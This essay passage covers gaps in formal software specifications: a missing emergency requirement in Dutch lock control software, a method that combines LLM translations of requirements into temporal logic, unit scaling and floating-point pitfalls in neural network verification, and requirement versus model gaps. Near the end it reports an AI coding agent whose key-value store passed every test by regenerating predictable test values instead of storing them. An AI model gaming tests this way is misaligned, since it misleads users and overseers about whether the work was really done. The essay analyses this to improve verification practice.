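The Princess Marijke complex in the Netherlands consists of two ship locks and a flood barrier between the Rhine and a canal to Amsterdam. A team had written requirements for its control software and generated a controller from them automatically. Groote and Volk (2025), in *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour of the Princess Marijke lock complex*, report that at least one essential requirement was missing, so the controller could start engines during an emergency. The team's simulations hadn't revealed the omission, and the team learned of it only from Groote and Volk.

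Groote and Volk wrote their own model of the controller in 374 lines and checked it against 53 separately written requirements. The checks exposed several mistakes in their model, from conceptual errors to copying errors. Writing the same intention twice in different forms helps because the two versions are unlikely to contain the same slip. It helps less if the same person misunderstands the intention both times.

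Some of the requirements show why knowledge of the site matters. Gates may move only when their traffic lights show red. If this rule applied to the flood barrier, a single broken bulb could keep it open during high water. Groote and Volk therefore allow the barrier to close once the controller has sent the command to turn its lights red, even if the lights don't respond.

Other questions had no agreed answer. A national standard requires the traffic lights to turn red when a lock enters emergency mode. Groote and Volk asked experts whether an operator may switch them back to green before the emergency ends, and the experts replied only that the question was interesting and relevant. Groote and Volk allowed it, as the earlier model had, although it felt unnatural to them. They came to believe that nobody had decided the "desired behaviour" of the locks. A survey of the operators would be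 stronger evidence, because Groote and Volk spoke with experts only a few times and avoided discussing the model in detail so as not to publish sensitive information.

A solver cannot determine whether the light should be allowed to turn green, because a version of S that permits it and a version that forbids it can both be consistent and satisfiable. Formalising the rule still helped by turning a vague instruction into a yes-or-no question that someone with authority could answer.

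### Several readings of one sentence

Ambiguity also causes trouble when a language model translates a requirement from ordinary English. "Stay in the blue region until you reach the brown region" can mean that the robot must eventually reach brown, or that it may stay in blue forever. A robot that goes from blue to brown satisfies both readings, so the designer doesn't need to know which one the user meant.

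Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, turn this idea into a method for producing controllers:

1. Ask a language model ten times to translate the requirement into linear temporal logic.
2. Discard formulas that are invalid or that no run can satisfy. An unsatisfiable formula logically implies every requirement, so it would appear to be a perfect translation.
3. Group formulas with the same meaning and rank the groups by how often they occur.
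4. Combine the k most frequent readings with "and".
5. Try to build a controller that satisfies the combination, and issue none if this fails.

A larger k makes it more likely that the combined formula implies what the user meant, but it can also make the task impossible. Bayat and Jungers choose k using requirements whose intended formula is already known. An error means that the method issues a controller although the combined formula doesn't imply the intended one. For n known specifications and a permitted risk α, they take the smallest k for which

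(total errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 300 specifications and α = 0.15, the total may be at most 44.15. (It can be a fraction because each specification has several English wordings, over which they average.)

They tested the method on 826 other specifications for a vehicle moving between coloured regions:

| Method | Controller issued | Issued, but the formula doesn't imply the intended one |
|---|---|---|
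| One translation | 88.54% | 22.68% |
| Combined, permitted risk 0.25 | 89.54% | 22.89% |
| Combined, permitted risk 0.20 | 86.33% | 16.40% |
| Combined, permitted risk 0.15 (k = 3) | 84.55% | 13.49% |
| Combined, permitted risk 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

At a permitted risk of 0.15, the method avoids about two fifths of the errors and issues slightly fewer controllers. These error rates are measured over all requirements. Among only the controllers issued, the error rate is about 16%, compared with 26% for a single translation. Some of the controllers counted as errors may still behave as intended, because a controller can meet a requirement that its formula doesn't imply.

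No value of k was good enough at a permitted risk of 0.10, so the method issued nothing. Even when Bayat and Jungers combined all the readings, the result was satisfiable and implied the intended formula for only 82.22% of the requirements. If every translation contains the same misunderstanding, combining them can't remove it.

A refusal also isn't a reliable sign of ambiguity. The combined formulas were rarely contradictory, and even with the correct formulas, Bayat and Jungers could build controllers for only 88.10% of the specifications. Most refusals therefore probably come from impossible tasks or limits on computing time. The statistical guarantee depends on new requirements resembling the known ones. In addition, people had reviewed only some of the "intended" formulas in the benchmark.

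### Metres in the specification, scaled numbers in the network

A correct specification can become wrong when it is translated for the verifier. Engineers usually rescale a network's inputs before training, so the numbers it receives are no longer in metres or seconds. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical method to connect proofs about physical quantities with proofs about the network's inputs and outputs.

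In their version of the crosswind car, a position m between −4 and 4 metres becomes n = (m + 4)/8, which lies between 0 and 1. The condition on the previous reading m₀, the current reading m₁ and the change in velocity c has to change accordingly:

| | In metres | In the network's units |
|---|---|---|
| P | −3.25 ≤ m₀, m₁ ≤ 3.25 | 0.09375 ≤ n₀, n₁ ≤ 0.90625 |
| Q | \|c + 2m₁ − m₀\| < 1.25 | \|c + 16n₁ − 8n₀ − 4\| < 1.25 |

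Suppose the designer forgets the conversion and applies the formulas for metres directly to n₀ and n₁. A network that computes c = n₀ − 2n₁ then satisfies Q, because c + 2n₁ − n₀ is always 0. But it steers the car off the road even without wind or sensor errors. If the car starts at rest on the centre line, its positions after the first five steps are 0, −0.5, −1.4, −2.5 and −3.6 metres, and the edge of the road is at −3 metres.

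The designer would discover this mistake by running a short simulation, or by asking a solver for an input that meets P and converting the answer back into metres. The solver might return n = −3.25, which represents a car 30 metres from the centre of a road 6 metres wide. The Vehicle language avoids the problem by letting the designer write the specification in metres and include the scaling formula. That formula must still match the one in the deployed software.

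### Exact arithmetic and the running network

A proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold when its calculations are rounded, as explained for VNN-LIB. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding made two verifiers give wrong answers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that correcting the verifier isn't enough, because the deployed network differs mathematically from the exact one.

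The order of additions is one reason. Standard 64-bit arithmetic can't store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. The same three numbers therefore give different sums:

- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Suppose the postcondition requires this sum to be at least 0.5. A verifier that adds in the second order gets exactly 1 and reports that the property holds, but a computer that adds in the first order gets 0, which violates the property. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and it may change from one run to the next. The result can also depend on precision. Calculated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

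Szász and colleagues prove that the usual ways of bounding a network's output, even with careful rounding, may miss outputs that occur when the arithmetic operations run in a different order. None of the verifiers they tested covered every possible deployment. If the deployed system always uses the same order, precision and rounding, a verifier can reproduce them exactly, but Szász and colleagues don't offer a tool that does this. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which engineers can limit the rounding error in advance.

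A designer can also leave a margin, for example by requiring the score for LEFT to exceed the score for RIGHT by 0.01. The margin must exceed the largest change that rounding can cause in the difference between the scores. This change is usually tiny for a small network with moderate weights, but a margin of 0.01 would be too small in the example with 2⁵³. Running the network on the actual hardware with different settings, especially on inputs where two scores are almost equal, can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

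### Requirement gaps and model gaps

ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Their sources include an insufficient specification and limited performance, such as a camera's poor view in fog. A *triggering condition* in the surroundings turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour. The standard doesn't apply to aircraft, but its terms fit the Warsaw landing, where a one-sided touchdown on a wet runway exposed a weakness in logic that worked as designed. The standard requires developers to search for triggering conditions, reduce the known hazards, and gather evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

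*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for software written by AI agents. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and the requirements they have recorded. The *model gap* is the difference between the real world and the model used for testing or proof. The recorded requirements can include a formal specification, so a missing case and an unsettled rule about traffic lights belong to the requirement gap. A false belief about landing gear or the order of additions belongs to the model gap.

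In one reported example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. Its version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program generated them again. The requirements didn't include keeping whatever values users supply, and the tests didn't resemble real use, where values are arbitrary.

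Krentsel and colleagues also define an *evaluation gap*, which exists when a test accepts a program that breaks the recorded requirements within the model. A sound proof can close this gap, but they argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed in an open, changing world. People find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state the rule behind it, and they often discover what they want only after seeing the system act. Software trained to predict their judgements could match every past one and still be wrong about a new case.

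This argument is strongest for systems that meet many unforeseen situations. For a robot on a ring of six cells, the designer can list every policy and decide which are acceptable. For a car or a payment agent, Krentsel and colleagues recommend a second loop around verification. In this loop, people monitor the deployed system, limit the damage it can do, and revise the requirements, the model or the tests when they reject its behaviour. Each revision requires a new check of the policy.
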